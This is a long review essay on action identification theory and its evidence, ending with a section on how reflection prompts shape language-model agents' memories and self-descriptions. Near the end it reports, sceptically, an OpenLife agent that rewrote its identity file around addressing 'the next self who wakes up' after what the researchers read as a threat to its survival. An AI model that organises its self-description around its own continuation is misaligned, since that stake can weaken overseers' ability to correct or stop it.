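Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza used the term *identity inflation* for thinking of a personally difficult action at too high a level to help with doing it. A nervous speaker who thinks "I'm impressing these people" isn't thinking of anything that would help her finish her sentence. They called the opposite mistake *identity fragmentation*, in which someone thinks about the separate parts of an action that is easy for them and loses their fluency. They suspected that inflation is more common, because the situations in which people perform are full of reminders of what is at stake. If somebody offers a reward, it is almost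 impossible not to think of the action as earning it. An audience or a competitor can have much the same effect. These reminders can keep a person's description high even while the action is going badly, which is when it should fall according to the theory.

Some early evidence for inflation comes from unpublished exam data from 1982. Students who described what they were doing during a difficult exam in terms such as "reading questions" tended to do better than those who described it only in higher terms, such as "demonstrating my intelligence". But students who are stuck have more time to worry about their intelligence, so poor performance may have led to the higher descriptions.

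The evidence for fragmentation comes mostly from sport. According to *In praise of conscious awareness*, skilled golfers putted worse when they attended to a specific part of their technique, such as the end of the clubhead's follow-through, than when they listened for tones while putting. Other researchers found similar effects in baseball batting and soccer dribbling. The usual explanation is that practice joins many small movements into a single unit, and that paying attention to the movements splits the unit up again, creating a chance of error at every join. The same article argues that the case against conscious attention is less clear for experts than these results suggest.

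Psychologists explain choking, which is performing far below one's usual skill under pressure, in both of these ways. Pennanen and Oksama (2026), in *Pressure in the spotlight*, contrast theories in which worry about the outcome distracts people from the task with theories in which pressure makes people attend too closely to their own movements. The first resembles inflation and the second fragmentation. Pennanen and Oksama also describe a study in which table tennis players chose worse shots only when something depended on the outcome, and hit the ball less accurately only when somebody was watching. This fits the idea that pressure can cause failure in two separate ways.

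In their own experiment, Pennanen and Oksama had thirty students switch rapidly between four computer tasks. They predicted that pressure over the outcome would hurt performance and that being watched would not, but they found no support for this. In unplanned analyses, being watched made performance worse, possibly because the tasks needed fast and precise mouse movements. Researchers therefore have difficulty predicting which kind of attention will hurt performance on a given task, and if they can choose either kind after seeing the results, their explanation will nearly always fit.

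Research on teaching movement skills is also relevant to action identification theory. Coaches often advise learners to attend to the effect of a movement (the swing of the golf club) rather than to the body (the arms). A golfer swings the club by moving her arms, so this is advice to think one step higher. *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021), which drew on 73 studies with 1,824 participants for one of its analyses, reported that the advice works. McKay, Corson and colleagues reanalysed the literature in *Reporting bias, not external focus* and attributed the apparent benefit to selective reporting of favourable results. Their reanalysis weakens one source of evidence that thinking about movements does harm. It also removes a finding that was awkward for the theory, which says that beginners should benefit from thinking about details, whereas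 the advice to attend to effects was supposed to help people who were still learning.

### Reading a speech to a camera

Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza ran what they described as the first direct test of the best-level claim. Fifty-two undergraduates, 45 of them women, were each filmed reading a prepared speech that called for tougher penalties for cheating. The experimenter told them, falsely, that a group of students would watch the recording. Half the speakers heard that these students favoured tougher penalties, and half heard that they thought the existing rules were sufficient.

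The researchers then tried to set the level at which the speakers thought about the task. They showed everyone a small red light on the camera that would supposedly blink whenever the speaker's voice was too weak to record. They told half the speakers that it would probably blink and that they should stay mindful of their voices, and it blinked ten times at random. They told the others that it probably wouldn't blink and that they should concentrate on being persuasive, and it never did. Four students who didn't know the hypothesis watched the tapes and counted every stammer, "um" and silence of more than two seconds. These were the average counts, for speeches that lasted about seven minutes:

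| Supposed audience | Speaker concentrates on persuading | Speaker monitors voice |
|---|---|---|
| in favour (easy) | 6.85 | 11.31 |
| sceptical (hard) | 10.85 | 8.15 |

The pattern fits the theory's prediction, and the interaction was significant, F(1,48) = 6.23, p < .02. With the easy audience, speakers who monitored their voices stumbled more than those who thought about persuading (p < .03). With the hard audience they stumbled less, but the difference was not significant (p < .19), and the data are compatible with anything from about seven fewer stumbles to one or two more. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of fragmentation than of inflation, at least in people's behavior.

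The speakers' own reports give inflation more support. On a seven-point scale, those facing the hard audience rated their anxiety at 5.42 if they were thinking about persuading and 3.71 if they were monitoring their voices (p < .002). Those thinking about persuading also felt somewhat less successful, though this difference narrowly missed significance. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their performance. Vallacher and colleagues concluded that disrupting novice speakers may be the most efficient way to calm them and make them more effective. These ratings support the claim about calming well, but the rest of the advice goes beyond them, especially as the experiment did not measure whether anyone would have found the speeches persuasive.

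The researchers considered three other explanations for the blinking light's effect. It might have distracted people, given them something harmless to blame for their nerves, or provided an excuse in case they did badly. They argued that distraction should have hurt everyone, especially the speakers with the hard task, while something to blame or an excuse should have helped and so could not explain the harm to speakers with the easy audience. This rules out each explanation by itself but not a combination. If the light distracted everyone but also reassured nervous speakers, it would hurt those with a friendly audience and help those with a sceptical one. A group that saw the light while concentrating on persuasion would have helped to separate the effects of the light from those of the level of description.

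The evidence that the light changed how people thought has a related problem. Speakers who monitored their voices endorsed low-level descriptions more strongly afterwards (4.61 versus 3.78). But the items behind this score included "watched the red signal light" and "monitored the way I spoke", which are simply what the experimenter had asked one group to do.

The same questionnaire offers limited evidence that people return to higher-level descriptions after they succeed. Speakers rated how well "impressing the audience" described what they had done. The highest averages came from the two groups that had stumbled least, those who thought about persuading an easy audience (4.66) and those who monitored their voices for a hard one (4.77). The second group had attended to mechanics for the whole speech, yet it endorsed this higher description as strongly as any other group. The lowest average,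 3.19, came from speakers who monitored their voices for the easy audience. The cycle predicts this return upward after a success, but most theories would probably also predict that people who feel they spoke well will say they made an impression.

### When the brake does not work

In healthy people, a low mood seems to help limit the upward drift. Watkins describes an experiment in which people in a happy mood chose more abstract descriptions on the 25-item questionnaire than people in a sad mood. He links this to control theory, which treats behaviour as attempts to close the gap between a goal and the present state. On that view, people feel bad when they close the gap more slowly than they expected, and the bad feeling prompts them to look at the details.

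Some people don't make this shift. Watkins's review found that people with depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress or social anxiety tend to think about negative events in abstract terms when concrete ones would be more useful. He suggests that this can trap them, because the more abstractly someone thinks of a goal, the more it matters to their sense of who they are and the harder it is to give up. A man who thinks he has failed at "writing a poem" can try again tomorrow or play music instead, but if he thinks he has failed at "being a creative person", he may be unable to make progress or let the goal go.

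## How does a description of an act become a description of the self?

The man who thinks he has failed at "being a creative person" has drawn a conclusion about himself as well as about a poem, a step called trait inference. The by-test only orders descriptions of an action, so action identification theory needs a further claim to get from actions to the self.

In their 1987 paper on self-presentation, Vallacher and colleagues argued that act identities become more *ascriptive* at higher levels, meaning that they attribute some quality to the person as well as reporting what happened. "Making marks on a paper" is true of anyone using a pencil, but "creating art" suggests imagination. Similarly, "seeking social approval" reveals more about a person than "talking to someone". The quality need not be flattering. Someone who describes a meal as "gaining weight" gives a different impression from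 someone who describes it as "getting nutrition".

Vallacher and Wegner's 1987 review ends by proposing that people learn about themselves from an action when they have a high-level identity for it in mind, and learn little when they know it only by its mechanics. Since people tend to describe their successes at a higher level than their failures, they should also draw more conclusions about themselves from their successes. A woman who repairs a lamp may decide that she is handy, but if the repair fails, she will be thinking about details such as the screws and be less likely to draw a conclusion about herself. This could give people a favourable view of themselves even if they had no wish for one.

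It can't be the full explanation, because people also conclude that they are stupid or clumsy. The link between success and high-level description is also not reliable. Dewitte and Lens found that some students who felt incompetent described their task at a high level.

### False feedback about personality

In 1986, Wegner, Vallacher, Kiersted and Dizadji tested whether attention to detail makes people open to a new view of themselves, as it seemed to make them open to a new meaning for an action. In their second experiment, they gave participants false feedback about their personalities, telling some that they were cooperative and others that they were competitive. People who had described their behaviour in detail accepted the feedback more readily than people who had described it in higher-level terms, and were more inclined to volunteer for activities that matched the feedback.

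People accept vague personality descriptions fairly easily, especially from an apparent expert, but that applies to everyone in the experiment and doesn't explain why the kind of description mattered. Using two opposite traits also helps rule out the possibility that thinking about details made people more eager to look nice. If it had, they should have welcomed "cooperative" and resisted "competitive".

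The commitment objection to the college experiment also applies here, since a person who has just described her behaviour in general terms may have committed to a view of herself.

The volunteering is the most interesting part because it suggests that a new self-description can affect what someone agrees to do. But a person who has just heard that she is cooperative may agree to a cooperative activity out of politeness or a wish to be consistent. Adults also have years of evidence about how cooperative they are, and a few minutes of thinking about details probably wouldn't outweigh it for long. Offering the same activities a few weeks later, in an apparently unrelated setting, would better test whether the feedback had changed how people saw themselves.

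### Describing a drawing to a stranger

People also use descriptions of their actions to influence what others think of them. Someone can call the same remark a "friendly question" to seem friendly or a "demand for information" to seem assertive. Vallacher and colleagues suspected that people do this more often than they describe their traits outright. They tested how success, failure and the listener's tastes affect the level at which people describe their actions.

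They asked 51 undergraduates, 37 of them women, to draw a digit and turn it into an imaginative picture within 15 minutes. The experimenter then pretended to have an art expert judge the pictures. He told some students, chosen at random, that their drawing showed unmistakable talent and was in the top 25%, and others that it lacked talent and was in the bottom 25%.

Each student also expected to meet a stranger of the same sex, and read a handwritten note, supposedly from this stranger, listing qualities the stranger liked in people. All the notes listed sincerity, honesty and a sense of humour. In one version the stranger also liked people who know they are good and admit it, in another the stranger also liked people who don't brag, and a third version added nothing. The students then rated how well 44 statements described what they had done, believing that the stranger would read their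 answers.

The researchers added up the ratings of six low-level statements, such as "Made pencil marks on a piece of paper", so the total could range from 6 to 42. Students who thought they had failed averaged 34.8 and those who thought they had succeeded averaged 29.1 (p < .03). This looks like the predicted effect of failure, but all of it came from the students who expected to meet someone who liked boasting:

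| The stranger's note | Told they succeeded | Told they failed |
|---|---|---|
| praised boastful people | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| praised modest people, or expressed no preference | 32.9 | 32.8 |

The averages in the bottom row follow from the published overall averages and group sizes. Among these 36 students, the feedback made almost no difference to the low-level ratings. The difference in the top row is very large and statistically significant (p < .001), but it comes from only 15 people.

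Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that successful students in the bottom row may have thought of their drawing in high-level terms but played it down. Students who read the note with no stated preference still assumed that the stranger liked modesty, rating his or her ideal friend at 2.2 on a scale from 1 (modest) to 7 (boastful). If they did play it down, the experiment had no neutral audience and can't show how the students described the drawing to themselves.

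Failure had surprisingly little effect on the higher-level descriptions. Students who had failed scored 34.4 on a set of statements about "creating art" if the stranger liked boasting and 33.6 if the note expressed no preference, about the same as the 33.3 scored by successful students who expected a modest stranger. Only failed students who expected a modest stranger scored much lower, at 11.1. Students favored "demonstrating talent", which directly names a quality of the person, more when they expected a boastful stranger than a modest one, and failure had no reliable effect on it. Vallacher and colleagues acknowledged that the listener's apparent values mattered more for these descriptions than whether the student had done well.

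The scores also reflect more than level. Agreeing with statements such as "Showed how unimaginative I am" lowered the "creating art" score, so a high score partly means that the student thought the drawing was good. The researchers grouped statements that people tended to endorse together, rather than using the by-test, so "Coordinated the movements of my fingers and hands" ended up in a supposedly high-level group about doing what is expected.

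The students seemed to understand that a stranger would draw conclusions about them from the statements. Successful students who expected a boastful stranger, and had therefore played down the mechanics, were the only group who expected to seem more arrogant than humble. Expecting a boastful stranger also changed how students rated their own drawing ability, to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those expecting a modest one. They gave these ratings after describing the drawing. They may still have been trying to impress the stranger, but some may also have begun to believe their own descriptions.

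Vallacher and colleagues doubted that the result would hold for actions people care about. Few students see drawing on digits as part of who they are, but a committed painter might describe her work in the same terms to everybody.

### Learning about yourself by watching yourself

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which holds that people often learn their attitudes by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. Its best-known application is to an experiment in which researchers paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) summarise Bem's explanation: students attributed their behaviour to the situation when the payment was large and to themselves when it was small. On this account, the students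 who received $1 inferred that they must have liked the task because the money didn't explain what they had said.

Bem's account starts with a behaviour that has already been described. But when the student praised the task, he was also making conversation with a stranger, doing the experimenter a favour and telling a lie, and each description suggests a different conclusion about him. Action identification theory adds an account of which description he is likely to have in mind when he draws a conclusion about himself.

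A man has given blood for years and thinks of it as "saving lives", and someone suggests that he does it to feel superior. Action identification theory predicts that he will reject this because he already has a high-level identity for giving blood. Self-perception theory predicts much the same for a different reason. Bem thought people infer their feelings from their behaviour mainly when their inner sense of those feelings is weak or unclear, and this man presumably knows how he feels about giving blood.

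Self-perception theory and action identification theory make different predictions if a nurse first gets the blood donor to concentrate on the needle, the chair and the clamp on the tube. His behaviour, reasons and past are unchanged, so self-perception theory gives no obvious reason for him to become more receptive. Action identification theory predicts that he will, because he is now thinking about the details instead of "saving lives". The coffee experiment fits this prediction, since its participants drank coffee every day and must have known what it did for them.

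Paying him would be a less useful test. Bem would expect him to attribute his behaviour to the money and to see himself as less generous. Vallacher and Wegner could expect the same, because they thought a reward makes people think of an action as a way to earn it.

The 1986 feedback experiment comes closer to separating the theories, because people heard the same kinds of feedback and differed in how they had described their behaviour. But writing a high-level description may also remind people of attitudes they already hold. In Bem's terms, this would make their inner sense of themselves clearer, so they would have less need for outside evidence.

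### High-level and low-level people

The theory also allows for lasting differences in how people describe actions. The Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire built from the 25 everyday actions, measures these differences by counting how many higher descriptions a person chooses, from 0 to 25.

In *Levels of Personal Agency*, Vallacher and Wegner (1989) used the form to distinguish high-level agents, people who typically think about the motives and larger meanings of what they do, from low-level agents, who typically think about the details. They associated the high level with greater competence, more planning, less impulsiveness, and a closer relation between people's actions and their self-concept, or general view of themselves. We would expect this closer relation if high-level identities carry information about the self, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone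 with a firm idea of who she is may find it easier to say what her actions are for.

*Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?* reports an internal consistency of 0.85 for the original form. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to different items are related, with a maximum of 1, and 0.85 is good. Single items correlate only 0.28 to 0.48 with the total, so the form needs many of them. *The Role of Abstraction*, a study of adolescents' creativity, used ten items chosen at random, which would lower the consistency to about 0.69 by the standard formula for shortening a test. The study classed everyone who scored 8 or more as having a high level and everyone else as having a low one, so a single answer could change a person's type.

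*Microfoundations of sensing capabilities*, a study of managers, used items from a workplace version of the form. For example, the options for "developing a budget" range from "listing expenses and revenues" to "managing funds". The study cites evidence that scores on both this version and the original are reliable over several months.

None of this measures upward drift. A woman who scores 20 in both January and June describes her actions at a high level but hasn't drifted, while a man who goes from 5 to 10 has drifted and still scores lower than she does. High test-retest reliability doesn't rule out drift either, because it usually means that people keep their positions relative to one another, which they would do even if everyone's score rose by three points. To detect drift, researchers would have to ask the same person about the same acts several times, and preferably let her answer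 in her own words, since the form offers only one step up from each lower description.

### Higher or just nicer?

A more serious problem with the form is that its higher descriptions sound more positive. For *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) asked about 600 people to rate how positive the options sounded. The higher descriptions scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the lower ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The gap ranged from practically nothing on some items to 1.5 standard deviations on others. Someone who describes locking a door as "securing the house" rather than "putting a key in the lock" may therefore be thinking about purposes or may prefer the option that sounds better.

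The problem extends beyond the questionnaire. *What do I think you're doing?* reports that people describe the good actions of someone they like at a higher level than that person's bad actions, and do the reverse for someone they dislike. They describe their own actions in the same way as those of someone they like. A person may therefore describe their actions at a higher level after a good week than after a bad one, even without a general tendency to move towards higher-level descriptions.

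### Does distance make descriptions more abstract?

Researchers have used the form most widely to test *construal level theory*, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that feel less likely or further away in time or place, and about people who seem less like them. For example, someone might think of a friend's wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but think about what to wear and how to get there when it is tomorrow.

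This is also a rival explanation for what Wegner, Vallacher and Kelly found in their wedding interviews. The couples may have chosen practical descriptions the day before because the wedding was close, and more meaningful ones a month earlier and a month later because it was further away.

In the first study of their 1998 paper, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of the form's actions, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose a description for each. Those who imagined next year chose more of the higher descriptions. The groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92), which is a large effect, but with so few people the plausible range ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

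Calderon and colleagues repeated this study and a similar one about place, and designed two more for likelihood and social distance. In all, 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, with nearly 3,000 people in each experiment. A positive d means that distance made people choose more of the higher descriptions:

| Near and distant versions | Original d | New d (95% interval) |
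|---|---|---|
| tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| a home near one's own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| a move that is 95% or 5% likely | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| a similar or a dissimilar person | none | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) |

The effect of time was barely distinguishable from zero, about a third of one answer on a 19-item form. The effect of social distance was larger but ran opposite to the prediction: people chose fewer of the higher-level descriptions for someone unlike themselves. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how positive the options sounded (d = 0.006). Participants had probably been giving the nicer descriptions to people who resembled them.

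Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They objected that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak, confusing or mixed up with how pleasant the options were. Their reanalysis of some of the data and a new study both showed an effect of distance in time.

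Some of these objections have more force than others. About a fifth of participants in the experiment about time failed a question on whether they were imagining tomorrow or next year, but leaving them out didn't change the estimate of 0.08. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, it should have appeared in the laboratories with good ones, yet the results varied little more between laboratories than chance would produce. (With fewer than 40 people per experiment in a typical laboratory, though, moderate differences would be hard to see.)

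The objection about pleasantness is stronger. Calderon and colleagues' analysis suggests that when an item's two options sound equally positive, imagining next year would raise the chance of choosing the higher-level one from 50% to about 55%. Distance in time may therefore have a real effect, but a much smaller one than originally reported.

Other replications have also mostly failed. Researchers at a Budapest conference, SIPS (2025), reported repeating a sample of 20 published studies of construal level theory, with 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was smaller than a correlation of .10.

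### What this means for action identification

According to action identification theory, people describe an action at a lower level when it is hard to carry out. The theory doesn't depend on distance raising the level, so it could be right even if construal level theory is wrong. The replications may even support the theory slightly, because if moving an event from tomorrow to next year hardly changes people's descriptions, closeness in time is a less convincing explanation for the practical answers that couples gave the day before their weddings.

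Before the main experiments, Calderon and colleagues checked five measures of abstract thinking by asking people directly to imagine events in more concrete or more abstract terms. Only scores on the Behavior Identification Form changed as they should. The form can therefore detect a change in how people think, so an insensitive questionnaire alone is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

Some of the project's results fit poorly with action identification theory, which says that people take the higher description when both are available. In Vallacher and Wegner's 1987 review, people chose it 66% of the time. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment about time, participants chose it for about 9 of 19 actions, or 48% to 50% depending on the distance in time. They chose it about half the time in the experiment about likelihood and 64% to 65% of the time in the one about place, the only result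 close to the original. These experiments used different subsets of the actions and asked people to imagine scenarios, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The higher options also sounded nicer, which should have made them more popular. A general preference for higher descriptions may be weaker than the theory's founders thought, or may depend heavily on which actions researchers ask about.

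The replications should also lower confidence in other striking results from small samples. The original study of distance in time had 32 participants. The coffee experiment had 40, the self-presentation study 51 and the speech experiment 52, each divided among at least four groups. Small studies can easily exaggerate an effect. The failure of one theory's small studies doesn't show that another's are wrong, but no comparable multi-laboratory project seems to have tested the main claims of action identification theory.

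Potts and Carlson's typing-like task is more directly relevant because they varied its difficulty. They also asked whether people felt in control of what they were doing, which psychologists call the sense of agency, and found that both kinds of difficulty affected this feeling. A person who doesn't feel she caused something has less reason to draw conclusions about herself from it. But difficulty may affect the description and the feeling separately. To find out whether a higher description itself gives people a stronger sense of control, researchers would need to change the description while keeping the task equally hard.

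## What does a reflection prompt ask a language model to do?

In experiments on action identification, the wording of researchers' questions affected people's answers. The wording of a reflection prompt may likewise affect what a language model writes when it reflects on its own records.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, introduced the design that many later systems build on. They filled a small simulated town, reminiscent of the game *The Sims*, with 25 characters and had a language model generate what each one did, planned and said. (The model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current ones.)

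### From a log to an insight

Their reflection procedure has seven steps:

1. The software saves whatever a character does or notices as a sentence with a time stamp, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". This growing list is the *memory stream*.
2. The model rates the importance of each new entry from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
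3. When the ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150, the software starts a reflection. This happened two or three times per simulated day.
4. The model receives the 100 most recent entries and has to name the "3 most salient high-level questions" that they can answer "about the subjects in the statements". For a student called Klaus Mueller, one question was what topic he was passionate about.
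5. The software searches the memory stream for entries that bear on each question. Earlier reflections count as entries too.
6. The model reads what the search found and answers the question "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The prompt's example format, "insight (because of 1, 5, 3)", has it list the entries that support each insight.
7. The software saves the insights in the memory stream, with pointers to those entries.

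The search in step 5 ranks entries by a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. Importance is the rating from step 2, and relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the question's. The software rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, and Park and colleagues set all the weights ($\alpha$) to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

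The scoring probably ranks insights above the entries they came from. "Klaus is passionate about research" should rate higher than "Klaus is reading a book" on a scale that runs from brushing teeth to a break-up. Retrieving an entry also resets its recency, so an insight becomes easier to find again once the software has used it.

Because reflections can cite other reflections, they form a tree, with observations at the bottom and more abstract statements further up. One of the published prompts lists an earlier reflection, "Klaus Mueller enjoys reading a book on gentrification", among the evidence for new insights. An observation elsewhere in the paper records only that he was reading such a book, so the model may well have added the enjoyment. The reflection then helped support the conclusion that he is dedicated to his research.

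Park and colleagues wanted the characters to generalise in this way. When a user asked Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the version without reflections picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research. The researchers also had 100 people rank the characters' interview answers by believability. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, the full system scored 29.9 and the version without reflections 26.9. This is good evidence that reflections make fictional characters more convincing, though the insights in those reflections can still be false.

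Even without a reflection step, the choice of records can change how a character describes itself. A user asked Isabella, a character who works in a café, what she was passionate about. When the model worked from a summary of all her experiences, she mentioned collaborating on events and keeping the café clean and organised. When it worked from the entries that the search had picked out, she talked about making people feel welcome and included. The summary had lost detail, but only the selected entries led to an answer that gave a purpose.

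### Two rounds with a software agent

Suppose that a software agent uses the same procedure and that its log contains these entries:

1. The agent edited line 40 of the date parser.
2. The agent reran a failing test, and it passed.
3. The agent built the project without errors.
4. The agent deleted an unused function.
5. The agent corrected a misspelled comment.

(Five entries can score at most 50 points between them, so they would have to be part of a longer log to set off a reflection.) In the first round, the model might pose the question "What is the agent trying to achieve?" and save two insights:

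6. The agent restored the build (because of 1, 2, 3).
7. The agent cleans up code when it finds a problem (because of 4, 5).

Entry 6 is a rise in the theory's sense, since the agent restored the build by editing line 40. Entry 7 is category generalisation, because it turns two cases into a rule without naming a purpose. In the second round, the model might ask what the agent cares about, retrieve entries 6 and 7, and conclude:

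8. The agent is a guardian of code quality (because of 6, 7).

This is trait inference. Entry 8 cites only other insights, so a reader checking it must follow the pointers down two levels, where part of the evidence is a misspelled comment. The log also omits who asked for the work. If a user had requested all five changes, "the agent does what users ask" would fit the entries just as well.

Several phrases in the prompts request these steps:

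| Words in the prompt | What they request | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| "high-level questions" | a question that a list of steps doesn't answer | "What is the agent trying to achieve?" |
| "about the subjects in the statements" | a conclusion about whoever acted | "What does the agent care about?" |
| "high-level insights" | a statement above the entries supplied | entry 6, then entry 8 |
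| "infer" | a step beyond what the entries state | the rule in entry 7 and the trait in entry 8 |
| "because of 1, 5, 3" | a statement that covers several entries at once | entries 6, 7 and 8 |

In the first round, "high-level" calls for something above "edited line 40". In the second, the model already has "restored the build", so the same phrase calls for something higher still. A fixed prompt can therefore produce increasingly high-level descriptions. The model must also produce five insights, even if the log supports fewer. The main restraints are that it must cite entries and, in the first prompt, use only the information given.

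The prompts don't define "high-level", so the model can satisfy them with a purpose, a rule or a trait. In the paper's example, the model produced a trait, that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification.

Another prompt in the same system is explicitly designed to make the model infer a character's traits. At regular intervals, the software searches for the character's "core characteristics" and has the model describe them. It combines the description with the character's name, age, innate traits, occupation and feelings about recent progress, and inserts this summary into the prompts for plans, reactions and conversations.

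The same model also writes more concrete descriptions when prompted to. To plan a day, it first writes an outline "in broad strokes", then divides the outline into hours and the hours into chunks of 5 to 15 minutes. For example, it breaks down a music student's afternoon of working on a composition into brainstorming ideas, taking a short walk and tidying his workspace.

### Asking what to do differently

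A reflection prompt can also ask a model to describe how to do something. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Labash and Gopinath (2023) tested an agent on household tasks in a text game, where it typed commands such as "go to desk 1". The software stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The model then received a prompt that said the attempt had failed, requested a new plan "with reference to specific actions that you should have taken", and instructed it not to summarise its surroundings. The software kept at most three of these reflections and supplied them when the agent retried the task.

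In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and it succeeded on the second attempt. Without reflections, it needed six attempts. The agent examines the mug with the lamp by finding the lamp, so "finding the lamp" is the lower-level description under the by-test, and this reflection moved toward the mechanics of the task.

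Given up to 12 attempts, the agent with reflections solved 97% of 134 such tasks, while an agent that simply tried again solved 75%. Reflection hardly helped on a simulated shopping site, where success rose from 33% to 35% with it and from 33% to 34% without it. This may be because the results depended more on the site's search engine than on the agent's plan.

The prompt may explain the move toward mechanics, because it asked for specific actions and included two worked examples of such reflections. The move resembles the way people return to a lower-level description after a failure, but it is no better evidence that models share this tendency than Klaus's insights are that models drift upward as people do. One of the worked examples also included a general rule, to try a different action when stuck in a loop, so even this prompt leaves room for category generalisation.

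Researchers still use this design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plan whenever it receives a reward of zero and keeps at most three of these plans.

The question in a reflection prompt determines what the model has to look for. In *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) had an agent reflect after successes as well as failures. They prompted it to explain what had worked and what it could generalise from that. With GPT-4o, the agent averaged 54.6 points out of 100 on simulated science tasks, compared with 45.3 for Reflexion. When it reflected only on failures, its average fell to 44.9. Developers therefore seem to have a practical reason to ask for generalisations. The study measured task scores, though, so it can't show whether the reflections also moved toward purposes.

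### What current systems write down

Agents now keep such text outside research simulations as well. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch of Anthropic's "dreaming" feature for Claude Managed Agents on 6 May 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents, gives each agent a set of text files that include a description of itself. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, extended OpenClaw and ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with no assigned task and a limited budget. The three systems handle their text differently:

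| | Who writes it | What evidence it must cite | When the agent gets it back | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | a model, in a scheduled job that developers can review | no requirement in the announcement | in later sessions that use the new memory store | mainly the task and the users |
| OpenLife | the agent, with background processes suggesting changes | policy changes must recur across episodes; no such rule described for identity | each time it wakes | how to act, and who the agent is |
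| OpenClaw | the template's authors, then the user or the agent | none, since the files are free text | in every normal session | the agent's voice, opinions and boundaries |

Of the three, dreaming is the least concerned with the agent's view of itself. A dream starts from an existing memory store, and developers can add 1 to 100 past session transcripts. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the output as a separate store, with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and "new insights surfaced". The original store doesn't change, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The patterns Anthropic listed at launch were recurring mistakes, workflows that agents converge on and a team's shared preferences. Harvey, a legal software company, used dreaming to retain workarounds for particular file types and reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests. A workaround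 is knowledge of how to do something, so a dream can improve an agent's work without giving the agent a grander purpose.

Developers can also tell a dream what to look for. A third-party guide, *Claude Managed Agents*, gives the sample instruction "Focus on coding-style preferences; ignore one-off debugging notes." A dream given that instruction would probably drop a record such as "fixed a failing test" and keep a general preference. Someone who saw only the two memory stores might conclude that the model prefers generalities, when the developer had requested them.

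OpenLife goes much further toward self-description. Its lowest layer is a network of single statements about events and facts. A middle layer records the results of the agent's actions and patterns of cause and effect. The agent uses these to write a policy file about how to act and identity files about who it is. A dedicated background process proposes changes to the identity files based on patterns in memory. The design therefore leads the agent from events to a self-description, which it receives at the start of each new session.

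The software woke the first of the six agents every five minutes, even at night, so the agent used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself "sami" and rewrote its identity file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Masumori and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can reorganise its self-description. That is possible, but this is only one episode, and the identity file already gave the agent an obvious place to write about itself.

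OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals. In late April the researchers replaced this with a description of the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also relabelled the two sides of its stored conversations from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". If an agent later wrote that it was a living being, it might only have been repeating its instructions. The agents could also find out about the project, and Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that this may have primed some of their self-reflection.

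OpenClaw's files give the agent a self-description before it has done anything. The *SOUL.md template* has the heading "Who You Are" and begins by telling the agent that it is "becoming someone". The *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling the file with tone, opinions and humour, and advises against a life story or a changelog. OpenClaw keeps operating rules in a separate file and warns against vague lines such as "maintain professionalism at all times". Users who follow this advice will give the agent a sharply worded character but no record of actions that might justify it.

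An agent can edit these files itself. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software puts the identity file into the prompt before the model responds. Klaus's insights reached the model only if the search retrieved them, but a line in this file reaches the model whether or not it is relevant to the task.

### Obedience or tendency?

A model that supplies high-level insights when prompted for them is following its instructions, which doesn't show that it tends toward higher descriptions. Likewise, the students who listed consequences of going to college did so because the researchers had told them to.

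A climb over several rounds is no more informative if every round uses the same prompt, since each round asks for a higher-level statement than the previous ones. A model that went beyond its instructions would provide better evidence. For example, the Reflexion prompt asks for specific actions. If an agent answered it by describing itself as a guardian of code quality, and nothing else in its input had suggested the phrase, the agent would be showing a tendency of its own.

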